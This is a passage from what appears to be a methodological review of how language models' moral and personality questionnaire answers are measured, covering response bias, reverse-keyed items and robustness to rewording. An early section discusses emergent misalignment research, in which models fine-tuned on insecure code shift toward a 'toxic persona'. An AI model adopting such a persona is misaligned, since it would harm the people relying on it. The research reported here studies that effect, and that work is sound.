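For Qwen3, Costa and Vicente also looked at the model's internal states. They gave each version 1,000 prompts of the form "You are roleplaying as the following persona", and recorded a vector of 4,096 numbers after each of its 94 layers. They then estimated how many independent directions the differences between personas occupied, using the participation ratio:

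PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one direction. Ten directions with equal variance give a PR of 10, and a single direction gives 1. The insecure version had a lower PR than the base and secure versions, most clearly in the last layers.

This measurement doesn't use the rating scale, so it is independent evidence that the insecure version represents personas differently. But PR can fall without the model losing any distinction. If the variance along one of those ten equal directions grew tenfold and the other nine stayed the same, PR would drop from 10 to about 3.3. PR would also drop if the other nine shrank instead, and a table of the individual variances would show which had happened.

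Other research gives some reason to take exaggeration seriously. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified a "toxic persona" feature in misaligned models' internal activity, which suggests that training strengthens a particular character. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, likewise treat misalignment in Qwen2.5 models as a persona that researchers can manipulate. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Guardrails*, mapped personality traits inside models and found that the geometry of these traits was highly stable between aligned models and their corrupted fine-tuned versions. This stability is hard to reconcile with a general breakdown, although the variance along one trait's direction could grow without changing how the directions are arranged. Costa and Vicente accept that a shift toward a darker character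 and a collapse of the persona model can occur together.

### The model that answered 5

The revised study replaced DeepSeek V3.1 with Qwen3.5. Costa and Vicente originally reported that, on average, S rose by 55% and R fell by 65%, compared with 70% and 75% in the revision. Qwen3.5's changes are close to the average of the other three families, so nearly all of the difference comes from removing DeepSeek.

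DeepSeek's coherence score fell from 96 to 28 after fine-tuning on secure code and to 7 after fine-tuning on insecure code. The insecure version answered nearly every open-ended question with code, so GPT-4o could score only 18 of its 240 replies. On the moral questionnaire, 75% of the insecure version's ratings were 5. DeepSeek's R fell by 36% after secure tuning and 35% after insecure tuning, while its S rose by 6% and 11%, respectively.

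Costa and Vicente now report this case separately, arguing that S is informative only while a model's answers still vary. The restriction is sensible, but they adopted it after seeing a model that didn't fit the pattern. If we add DeepSeek back as a fifth family, the average rise in S after insecure tuning is 58%, and the extra loss of R compared with the control is 12 percentage points instead of 15. Future studies could set a limit in advance, for example by excluding any version that gives the same rating in more than 70% of its replies.

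The indices themselves were of little use as a warning. The insecure DeepSeek had an S of 0.88, well within the range of the fifteen benchmark models, and an R of 2.66, almost the same as its secure version.

Like DeepSeek, the insecure GPT-4o gave high ratings on everything when it answered without a persona. It averaged 5.00 on Authority/Respect, up from 2.35 for the base model, and 5.00 on Fairness/Reciprocity. Neither score varied over ten repetitions. If stability is measured by repeated ratings, the respect for authority that the model gained from training on insecure code counts as perfectly stable.

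To check whether the insecure versions were simply playing a villain, Costa and Vicente had the base models answer as eight toxic characters, including a corrupt gang enforcer and a cult lieutenant. Playing these characters, the base GPT-4o averaged about 1 on Harm/Care and Fairness/Reciprocity and 4.2 on Authority/Respect, whereas the insecure version averaged above 4 on all five foundations. None of the characters matched the insecure version's profile. A habit of choosing high numbers would produce that profile, and the moral questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items to reveal such a habit.

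## Evidence from reverse-worded items

Repeated ratings can't show whether the insecure version of GPT-4o had stronger moral concerns or a habit of choosing high numbers, because either would produce high ratings. Items worded in the opposite direction can help, because stronger moral concerns should lower the ratings on those items, while a habit of choosing high numbers would still raise them.

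The personality test items "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both concern neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or upset. The first is forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates more of the trait, and the second is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less. An anxious person rates the first high and the second low, while someone who habitually chooses high numbers rates both high.

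### Separating trait from bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this idea as a measurement model. A respondent's rating of an item is

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + e

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b raises or lowers the respondent's ratings on every item, and e is noise specific to the item.

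Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The mean of the forward items, F, is then close to θ + b, and the mean of the reverse items, V, is close to 2m − θ + b. Half the difference between the two means gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

estimated trait = m + (F − V)/2

estimated bias = (F + V)/2 − m

Suppose two invented respondents, Anna and Ben, rate neuroticism items from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3.

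| Respondent | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.1 | +0.1 |
| Ben | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | +1.1 |

A test with only forward items would give Anna and Ben the same neuroticism score, 4.2. On a test with only reverse items, the scorer subtracts each rating from 6 so that a high score still means more neuroticism. Anna would then score 4.0 and Ben 2.0, so Anna would still look anxious but Ben would look calm. The gap between a person's scores on the two tests is twice their bias toward agreeing.

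More generally, if a share p of the items are reverse-keyed, the expected score is θ + (1 − 2p)b. The full bias enters the score when every item is forward-keyed and cancels out when half are reverse-keyed.

The estimators count anything that moves forward and reverse ratings in the same direction as bias, even when it has another cause. A model that recognized an item's topic but not its direction might rate "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" alike because both are about nerves, and it would appear biased. The estimators also fail to detect bias in a model that answers 3 to everything. Its estimated bias is zero and its estimated trait is average, although its answers depend on the items no more than those of a model that always answers 5. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out any preference for the midpoint or the ends of the scale.

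### Fifty-six models compared with people

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, and a set of tests of risk preference. Between 40% and 60% of the questionnaire's items for each trait are reverse-keyed. The risk tests added 24 instruments, for a total of 29. The researchers compared the models' answers with existing answers from 20,993 people on personality and 1,507 on risk.

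Some of the risk instruments use choices between gambles instead of statements to rate. The equivalent of reverse keying is to label the risky option A in some problems and B in others. A model that consistently chooses the risky option then switches letters between problems, while a model biased toward the letter B keeps answering B.

Forty-six of the models have open weights and between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The other ten are proprietary and include three versions each of Claude and GPT-5.4. The models answered each item in a fresh conversation, at a temperature of zero and without a persona.

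For each trait, the researchers correlated the forward and reverse means across respondents. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with high forward means then have low reverse means. If they differ mainly in bias, both means rise and fall together and the correlation is positive.

| Respondents | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
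|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 models | +0.73 | +0.64 | +0.81 | +0.61 | +0.68 |
| 51 models whose answers varied | +0.63 | +0.57 | +0.74 | +0.55 | +0.59 |
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

The second row leaves out five models that gave all 300 items the same rating. Four are small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, but the fifth, TildeOpen-30b, has 30 billion. The correlations stay clearly positive without these five models.

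Under the measurement model, the correlation ρ also gives the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

bias share = (1 + ρ)/2

By this formula, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of the differences between people. When the five constant models are excluded, bias accounts for between 78% and 87% of the differences between models.

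These percentages describe differences between models, not the share of any one model's answer that bias determines, which need not be 81% to 90%. Suppose the models' true levels of agreeableness had a standard deviation of 0.1 and their biases one of 0.25. Bias would account for 86% of the variance, although a typical bias would be only a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Developers train their models toward similar behaviour, so a small spread in traits would not be surprising.

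The absolute size of the bias therefore also matters, and it varies widely. Meyer and colleagues averaged it over the instruments that have both regular and reverse-worded items. On their index, the average person scored 0.09, while the models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99. The proprietary models averaged 0.23 and the open ones 0.48. The typical proprietary model was no more biased than the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion.

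Among the open models, larger ones had slightly less bias on every trait, but none of these correlations was statistically significant. The ten proprietary models are the most similar to those in the moral benchmark, but ten is too few to estimate how much of the variation between such models comes from bias. Their mean scores on forward- and reverse-worded items also correlated positively, though less strongly than those of the open models.

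### Consistent answers without a trait

Psychologists usually check whether the items of a scale belong together by calculating Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. For a scale of n items whose ratings correlate with each other at r on average, it is approximately

alpha = nr / [1 + (n − 1)r]

An alpha above 0.7 conventionally counts as acceptable. Researchers may take a high alpha across a set of language models as evidence that the scale measures a real trait on which the models differ.

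Bias can also produce a high alpha. Suppose models differed only in how high they tended to rate everything. Any two forward items would then correlate, because a model that rated one high would rate the other high too. If the average correlation were 0.61, a ten-item scale would have an alpha of 0.94. But if half the items were reverse-keyed, each reversed item would correlate negatively with each forward one after the scorer flipped its ratings. The positive and negative correlations would almost cancel, and alpha would fall below zero.

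Meyer and colleagues found something close to this. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was near zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items. In people, that correlation was −0.41, and balanced instruments remained clearly consistent.

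Several of the 29 instruments are parts of the same questionnaire, so they are not 29 independent tests. But the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions the researchers tried, which varied whether the model could see earlier items, whether they read its answer from text or from logits, and the order of the options. The correlation was also nearly the same for models above and below 7.5 billion parameters.

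Many reverse-keyed items contain a "not", and language models often handle negation badly. The researchers therefore recalculated the personality correlations using only reverse-keyed items without negation, and the results barely changed. This rules out mishandled negation, the simplest reason a model might miss an item's direction, but not other reasons.

A different kind of misleading consistency appears in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used the open model Qwen3-14B to simulate American adults answering questions about retirement. Some prompts gave only seven demographic facts about a person, such as age, income and education. Others also included that person's answers to hundreds of other survey questions. The researchers compared the simulated answers with Jacobs-Lawson and Hershey's published results from 270 working adults.

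One of the scales measures future time perspective, or how much someone thinks about and plans for the future. Its alpha was 0.75 among the real adults, 0.71 for the agents given only demographic facts, and 0.55 for the agents given survey answers. Judged by alpha alone, the demographic agents would seem to be the better imitation.

Garzón and colleagues therefore also measured how much the agents differed on each item. The demographic agents had an average item variance of 0.65, compared with 1.21 for the agents with survey answers, but their items correlated more strongly (0.25 compared with 0.15). The researchers conclude that the demographic agents gave stereotyped answers, which varied together within a narrow range.

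A habit of choosing high numbers can't explain this result, because four of the six items on that scale are reverse-keyed. Reverse-keyed items would therefore not have revealed the problem, which showed up in the item variance. However, the researchers did not have the real adults' individual answers, so they could not check which agents had the more realistic variance. On the financial risk tolerance scale, the demographic agents had a higher alpha but slightly more item variance than the others, so high consistency does not always come with a narrow range.

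Repeated questioning would not have revealed the narrow range either. In a separate check, Garzón and colleagues asked thirty agents the same question fifteen times each. On a numerical question, an agent's single answer never differed from its majority answer by more than 10%, and for most agents the two were identical.

### Yes-saying and no-saying

The best-known response bias in people is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. The bias that Meyer and colleagues found is not simply acquiescence, because some models lean toward high numbers and others toward low ones. The researchers consider this evidence against sycophancy, a trained tendency to please the user, which they would expect to push models in the same direction. A model's tendency to describe itself favorably would not explain the bias either, because claiming to be agreeable and denying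 being anxious would show up in the estimated trait rather than in the bias. The researchers do not know what causes it.

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models directly for yes-saying, using classification tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. For example, Braun asked a neutral question about whether a contract clause was valid or void. In other versions, Braun asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed that it was valid.

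In English, the models answered "no" to the plain yes/no version 31% to 203% more often than they chose the equivalent option in the neutral version. Braun concludes that the models lean toward "no" in English, whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement. In German and Polish, the wording changed the answers, but in no clear direction.

Braun's counts also allow a test like the half-sum estimator, and it gives a different result. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of the questions "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so half its answers across the two questions should be "yes". The table shows the percentages from Braun's counts for the 3,394 English texts.

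| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | "Yes" across both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By this test, four of the models lean toward "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. The two results differ because Braun compared the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with how often the model had chosen the second option in the neutral version. But "no, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times in the neutral version, so consistent answers would have included 2,915 noes, but it answered "no" 1,390 times.

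The double negative may also have confused the models, in which case the extra "yes" answers would reflect that confusion more than a preference for the word. The shift toward "no" in the plain yes/no version does not depend on the "disagree" question, but it could mean that the neutral version favoured whichever option came first. Braun's data are therefore good evidence that wording changes the answers, but weaker evidence for a general preference for "no".

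### A stable bias leaves R unchanged

When researchers ask each item several times, the measurement model needs one more term. A single repetition gives the rating

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + e + u

where u is the part that changes from one repetition to the next. Within a cell, everything except u stays the same, so the standard deviation of the ten ratings is the standard deviation of u. The trait and the bias both drop out, and so does any noise that belongs to the item.

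The robustness index R therefore can't distinguish a model like Anna from a model like Ben. If their answers varied equally little between repetitions, they would have the same high R, even though Ben's ratings hardly depend on the items' content. A strong bias can even raise R by pushing ratings to an end of the scale.

This argument requires the bias to stay the same between repetitions. Meyer and colleagues report that a model's bias is stable in direction and size from one set of items to another. However, they took one answer per item at temperature zero, so their data contain no sampled repetitions. The bias was also most stable within a questionnaire and less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks.

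Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, did sample repeatedly. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how concrete, funny or masculine a word is. The models rated each word five times at a temperature of 1. The researchers then divided the variance of the ratings into four parts:

- agreement among the models about a word
- each model's general tendency to rate high or low, which they call bias
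- each model's own view of particular words
- whatever remained, mainly variation between repetitions

Only the last of these would affect R. Bias was a separate and lasting part of the ratings, and it was substantial when models rated how strongly they related a word to morality or rules. But this method has no reverse-keyed items, so it can't distinguish a habit of choosing high numbers from a tendency to connect more things with morality. Either could give a model a high average on that question, and the method counts both as bias.

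The same data also suggest that models differ in more than their response habits. Model-specific responses to particular words accounted for an average of 16.9% of the variance, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women. A model's deviations on one quality were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other qualities than from other models' deviations. Models can therefore have stable responses to specific content, but R does not show whether a given model's repeatable ratings reflect such responses.

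### What follows for the moral questionnaire

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* has no reverse-keyed items, so p is zero in the measurement model and every foundation score is the trait plus the full bias.

The questionnaire's unscored item about being good at math offers a small check, because a respondent who rates it as highly relevant to right and wrong is probably giving high numbers to everything. The benchmark uses only the thirty scored items, so it omits this one.

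Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk preference, so their results don't establish how large the bias is on moral items. The average bias was larger for risk (0.51) than for personality (0.30), and it could be different again for moral values. Models playing personas may also respond more to the content of items than models answering as themselves. The design problem still applies to moral items, because with only forward-keyed items, neither a high alpha nor a high R is evidence that the ratings reflect a moral concern.

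Differences between a model's foundation scores are more informative than the scores themselves, because a uniform bias cancels when we subtract one score from another. Each foundation has three relevance items and three agreement items, so a bias that differs between those two formats also cancels. Without a persona, GPT-4.1 scored 3.6 points higher on Fairness/Reciprocity than on Purity/Sanctity, and a uniform bias could not produce that gap.

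GPT-4.1 Nano's averages differ by at most 0.9, which is comparatively little, but a gap of about a point does not by itself show that a model ignores the items. In the human sample that *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses, Loyalty, Authority and Purity score 5 to 7 points lower than Care and Fairness on sums of six ratings, or about one point per item.

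Subtracting removes the overall level of moral concern along with the bias, so it can't show whether the insecure GPT-4o's high scores on every foundation reflect moral concern or bias.

A bias shared by every persona doesn't affect the susceptibility index S, because it moves all the persona means by the same amount. But the model may play some characters as people who agree with everything and others as people who reject everything, and S would then include those differences in response style.

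Costa and colleagues illustrate large shifts with three personas. One raises scores on Authority/Respect and Purity/Sanctity, and another raises scores on In-group/Loyalty and Fairness/Reciprocity. A uniform bias would not easily explain such selective changes. The third lowers scores on most foundations, which could mean that the character has few moral concerns or that the model plays it as someone who gives low ratings.

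With reverse-keyed items, researchers could treat the hundred personas as a hundred respondents and correlate their mean ratings on forward and reverse items. A negative correlation would show that the personas differ mainly in how they respond to the content of the items. Costa and Vicente may already have suitable data, because the Big Five Inventory they gave to the three versions of GPT-4o contains reverse-keyed items, such as "is reserved" for extraversion. If the insecure version rated both kinds of item high, a habit of choosing high numbers would become a much more likely explanation for its moral profile.

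Reverse-keyed moral items are hard to write. The opposite of "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" might be "Children should learn to question people in authority", but many people would agree with both. The relevance items have no natural opposite, since someone who considers emotional suffering irrelevant to right and wrong can already choose 0. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items without changing their wording. They have not tested this, but they found that reversing the scale on every item does not solve the problem.

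## Evidence from changing the question, the scale or the context

A person with a settled view would pick the same answer even if a questionnaire listed its options in reverse order. A high R doesn't show that a model would do so, because Costa and colleagues sent the identical prompt every time. Other researchers have changed the answer scale, the wording, the language or the preceding conversation, and checked whether the answers stayed the same.

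### Changing the answer scale

Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, tested eight open-weight models from four families, both before and after instruction tuning, on 1,235 opinion questions. They gave each question five reworded answer scales, put its options in six orders and labelled the options in four ways.

Before instruction tuning, the models favoured options near the start of the list, and their answers depended on the labels. Some answers switched sides on the same question. Instruction tuning cut the variance of the answers by about half, which lowered the standard deviation by about 30%.

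Giving the same answer after the options are reordered is better evidence of a stable opinion than a small spread on a single prompt. A model that always chose the first option would have no spread on a single prompt, but the opinion it appeared to hold would change whenever the options moved. A model that mostly chose the middle of the scale would pass a reversal test without having a view, because reversing the order leaves the middle in place.

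Removing the labels made the tuned models more consistent when the options came in random order. Kandlinger and colleagues explain this as a conflict between a label and the option it stands for. The labels are harder to remove from the moral questionnaire, because the digits from 0 to 5 are the answers. Reversing what the digits mean would show whether a model tends to choose a particular digit regardless of its meaning, but the benchmark keeps the meanings fixed.

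Models can also favour the end of a list. In *QSTN*, a paper presenting software for running questionnaires on language models, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) summarise their earlier tests of nine models. All nine chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option more than twenty times as often when it came last. That ratio doesn't show how many answers changed, since it could describe a rise from 1% to 21% or from 4% to 84%.

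The same tests covered eight kinds of change to the prompt. The table shows the share of responses that stayed fully robust under four of them.

| Model | Options reversed | "Don't know" removed | Keyboard typos | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 76% | 66% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 73% | 58% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 81% | 60% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 39% | 23% | 16% |
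| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 11% | 0% | 2% |

These models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. Averaged over all nine models, 37% of responses stayed the same when the options were reversed, 36% when the question was paraphrased and 40% when keyboard typos were added. Typos don't change a question's meaning, so subtle differences in meaning between paraphrases probably can't explain most of the instability. However, Kreutner and colleagues don't report how often responses stayed the same when the identical prompt was sent twice. If some responses would have changed anyway, the altered prompts caused less of the instability than the table suggests.

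Whether a scale has a middle option can also affect R. Six of the nine models chose the middle option significantly more often when a five-point scale offered one, and eight did so with an eleven-point scale. A model without a clear view could answer 3 every time on a scale from 1 to 5, but the moral questionnaire has six points and no middle, so the model has to choose a side. If its replies split between the two sides, its R falls, even though its view is the same on both scales.

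Adding options tends to lower repeatability too. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations about responsibility in healthcare cases and recorded how often each gave its most common answer. For responsibility for one's behaviour, the median was 84% on a five-point scale and 63% on a seven-point scale. The cases also differed, but the finer scale could explain most of the gap. Suppose a model's position varies in a bell curve around the middle of a line and falls in the middle fifth 84% of the time. If the line were divided into seven equal parts instead, the position would fall in the middle part about 68% of the time.

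The way researchers obtain an answer also affects how stable it is when the scale changes. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open models predict how individual Americans and Germans had answered political questions. They listed the options in the original and the reversed order, each with and without an index such as A, B and C. They measured agreement across these four versions with Fleiss's kappa, which extends kappa to more than two sets of answers. The table gives the results for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters.

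| How the researchers obtained the answer | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.27 |
| Probabilities of the first token, valid options only | 0.53 |
| The model writes one valid option | 0.74 |
| The model answers freely, then classifies its own answer | 0.76 |

Ahnert and colleagues pooled the changes of order and index, so their figures don't show the effect of reversal alone. The figures do show that an answer without sampling noise can still depend on the layout of the scale. Costa and colleagues also used first-token probabilities to calculate the effect of temperature on OpenAI's models. They instructed the models to start with the number, which should reduce irrelevant first tokens but would not remove a preference for particular digits.

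### The same item in two questionnaires

Some questions appear in more than one psychological questionnaire, so researchers can retest a model in a slightly different setting. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires at a temperature of 1, with one item in each request.

Three items appeared twice in the same questionnaire, with identical prompts. The models gave the same answer both times in 70.5% of 139 valid pairs, and the answers correlated at 0.55. Like the benchmark, these pairs measure plain repetition, but at a higher temperature and with only three items. Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same answer scale. Each model's average standardised answer to these 35 items correlated at 0.915 between the two questionnaires, across the 50 models.

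Averaging helps because chance differences between answers partly cancel. A correlation of 0.55 implies that chance accounts for about 45% of the variance of a single answer. Averaging 35 answers makes the variance due to chance 35 times smaller but does not reduce any tendency that affects all the answers alike.

A rough calculation shows how much averaging can change what a score measures. If the three repeated items are typical of the other 35, and each answer combines a general tendency to score high or low, a response to the particular item, and chance, then shares of 13%, 42% and 45% respectively would produce both correlations. The general tendency would account for 83% of the variance of the 35-item averages, but only 13% of the variance of a single answer. The averages would be highly reproducible, but they would lose most of the information about how the models responded to particular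 items.

That general tendency could be a trait or a response bias. Response bias accounted for most of the differences between models in Meyer and colleagues' personality data. Plisiecki and colleagues found that a single dimension explained 47.1% of the variance in models' scores across all 45 questionnaires. This dimension was related partly to how readily the models attributed inner experiences to themselves and partly to how socially desirable the items were. Two questionnaires with different names can therefore reliably measure much the same tendency.

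The correlation of 0.915 measures rank-order stability, the extent to which respondents who score higher than others on one occasion also do so on another. A shift or stretch that affects all respondents equally doesn't change the correlation, because we subtract the group's average on each occasion and divide by the group's spread to calculate it. For example, if three models score 2, 3 and 4 on one version of a questionnaire and 1, 2 and 3 on another, the correlation is 1 even though every model has dropped a point.

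Rank-order stability is useful if a new answer scale makes every model choose lower numbers, because it can still capture the differences between models. But it doesn't show whether a model agrees with a statement at all. It also doesn't rule out response bias, because a model that rates everything high on both versions keeps its high rank.

### Changing the wording or the language

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, separate the effect of repeating a prompt from the effect of rewording it. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. They asked about each act with opposite terms, such as "wrong" and "right", and sent some prompts three times. They also swapped the order of the options when models chose between lettered answers.

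For each story, the researchers calculated the share of replies that judged the act wrong under each of the two questions. As with reverse-keyed items, the judgment is the average of the two shares. The wording bias is half the difference between them (the "wrong?" share minus the "right?" share).

For yes/no answers to ordinary questions, the average wording bias was −0.11, a preference for "no". For example, a model might answer "yes" to "Was it wrong?" 69% of the time and "no" to "Was it right?" 91% of the time. Averaging the two figures cancels the bias and gives 80% as the rate at which the model judges the act wrong. When choosing between lettered options, the models also tended to favour the second option and the option that contained the term used in the question.

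Rewording a question changed the models' judgments more often than repeating it did. When models answered ordinary questions in a free sentence, three replies to the same prompt disagreed in 2.5% of cases, which implies that two replies would differ in about 1.7%. Switching to the opposite term changed the judgment in 8% of comparisons for free sentences and 27% for lettered options. The study counts these two kinds of change by somewhat different rules, so the comparison is only approximate.

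Researchers can also misread a reply that never varies. If someone asks "Do you not agree with what she did?", a model's reply may begin with "Yes" and then express either agreement or disagreement. Huang, Lu and Cai used another language model to classify the meaning of each whole sentence, and compared the results with a fixed rule for reading the first word. The two methods disagreed on 3.3% of replies to ordinary questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. Ten replies could therefore all open with "Yes" while researchers record the opposite of what the rest of each reply means. This mistake is less likely with the moral questionnaire, because its digits have defined meanings.

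The models' moral judgments also carried over between languages. To find what was distinctive about each model, the researchers took its judgments and subtracted the models' average judgment of each story in the same language, along with the model's own overall average. They then compared each of the 48 combinations of model and language with the others to find its closest match. With lettered options, the closest match was the same model in another language for 39 of the 48, compared with about five expected by chance.

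This is stronger evidence of stable judgments than a high R, because nothing in the wording stayed the same. But the number fell to 15 of 48 with free sentences. The researchers suggest that free sentences may give less detail for telling models apart, since 81% of their scores were at one extreme or the other, compared with 49% for lettered options. They have not established that this is the reason, so it is unclear how much the match depends on the answer format.

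Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, also found models relatively consistent. They put 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to models including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, and compared answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations into four languages. The models were less consistent in languages other than English and on topics outside the United States. Even Yi, a Chinese model, was less consistent in other languages than in English.

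*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) found that results differed little across four instructions that told models, in different words, to answer consistently with a person's earlier survey responses or just to be a consistent respondent. Telling the models to be inconsistent did change their answers, so they were not simply ignoring the instructions.

### Changing the conversation

The moral benchmark puts each item in a fresh conversation. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, instead asked the questions one after another, so the model could see the earlier questions and its own answers. Their test, PERSIST, covers 25 open models and more than two million responses. It uses 71 items from two personality questionnaires, in 250 random orders, and 100 paraphrases of each question.

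The researchers set the temperature to zero in most of these tests, so R would be close to infinite if they repeated the same conversation. But when they changed the order of the questions, the answers to a given question had a standard deviation of more than 0.3, even in models with over 400 billion parameters. The reciprocal of 0.3 is 3.3, about the same as the lowest R in the moral benchmark. The questionnaires and scales differ, but the calculation shows that a model can have near-perfect repeatability and still give variable answers when the conversation changes.

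Larger models varied less overall. Tosato and colleagues point out that these models' average scores were also more extreme, so some of the lower variation may only reflect where their ratings fall on the scale. For the larger models, paraphrasing the questions added to the variation that reordering caused.

The researchers also tested paraphrased questions with and without the earlier part of the conversation. Including it made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters more variable and the four larger models less variable. The reported p-value for the larger group is below 0.001. A signed-rank test on four models can't give a p-value below 0.125, so the test must have treated individual questions as its data points. This makes the result good evidence about those four models, but not about large models in general.

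Models' answers varied about as much as before when Tosato and colleagues rewrote the items to suit language models, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects". This suggests that the answers aren't erratic simply because many items describe human experiences.

Letting the models reason before they answered increased the variation in every model family the researchers tested, including Claude. These tests used a temperature of 0.6 and changed the order of the questions, so they don't show how much of the variation would appear if the conversation stayed the same. Libovický likewise found in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* that asking for reasoning first, or changing how the software selects the next token, significantly affected results on the World Values Survey.

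Repeating a question in the same context does not reveal how context affects the answers, however many answers researchers collect. Kreutner and colleagues had models predict how warmly 7,530 Americans would rate various social groups from 0 to 100, then measured how far the predicted distributions of ratings were from the real ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the distance was 14.73 when each question came in a separate conversation and 13.56 when all sixteen came in one prompt. The reported uncertainty across three runs with different random seeds was about 0.01, far smaller than the difference between the two formats.

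A long conversation can also change a model's behaviour while its self-ratings stay almost the same. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the self-ratings of models playing characters with pronounced traits changed by an average of 0.20 points between the sixth and eighteenth turns of a conversation. Observers' ratings of those characters fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the character.

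### How much of the variation R measures

To see which of these changes R can detect, we can write a model's rating of one item, while playing one persona, as

rating = usual answer + effect of wording + effect of context + chance

Here wording includes the format and order of the answer scale, and context is whatever comes before the question. If the three effects are independent, the variance of the ratings is

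total variance = V(wording) + V(context) + V(repetition)

A fuller version would add a term for wordings whose effects depend on the context. The benchmark keeps the wording and the context fixed, so R depends only on V(repetition).

The table shows how this can affect a comparison between two invented models. For simplicity, each model's standard deviations are the same for every persona and item.

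| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation from repetition | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation from wording | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation from context | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Repetition's share of the total variance | 4% | 82% |
| R | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| One divided by the total standard deviation | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Model A appears three times as robust as model B on R, but model B is more stable when we include all three sources of variation. None of the studies above reports all three parts of the variance for the same models and items, so we don't know how often the ranking of real models reverses in this way. PERSIST's results at temperature zero resemble model A's, because nearly all their variation comes from the order or wording of the questions.

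The decomposition also shows how researchers could use their requests better. Suppose they want to estimate model A's average rating over the many possible wordings of an item, in a fixed context, and can make only ten requests. If they send one wording ten times, the variance of the estimate is 0.16 + 0.01/10, or 0.161. If they send ten wordings once each, the variance is (0.16 + 0.01)/10, or 0.017. The second design is far more precise, but it doesn't let them separate the effect of wording from chance.

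Sending five wordings twice each is a good compromise. The variance of the estimate is 0.16/5 + 0.01/10, or 0.033, and the two replies to each wording let researchers estimate V(repetition). The expected variance between the five averages is V(wording) plus half of V(repetition), so researchers can estimate V(wording) by subtracting half of V(repetition) from the variance they observe. With the benchmark's personas and items, this design would need no more requests than Costa and colleagues sent.

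## Comparison with other measures of values and with people

If a model has a stable value, we expect it to appear in what the model writes and chooses as well as in its questionnaire ratings. Several recent studies compare these kinds of evidence. Studies of people who answer the same moral question on different days give some idea of how much stability to expect.

### Questionnaire scores and realistic replies

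Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared eight open models' questionnaire scores with the probability that the models would give certain replies to everyday requests. They used two questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and two on the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, security and power.

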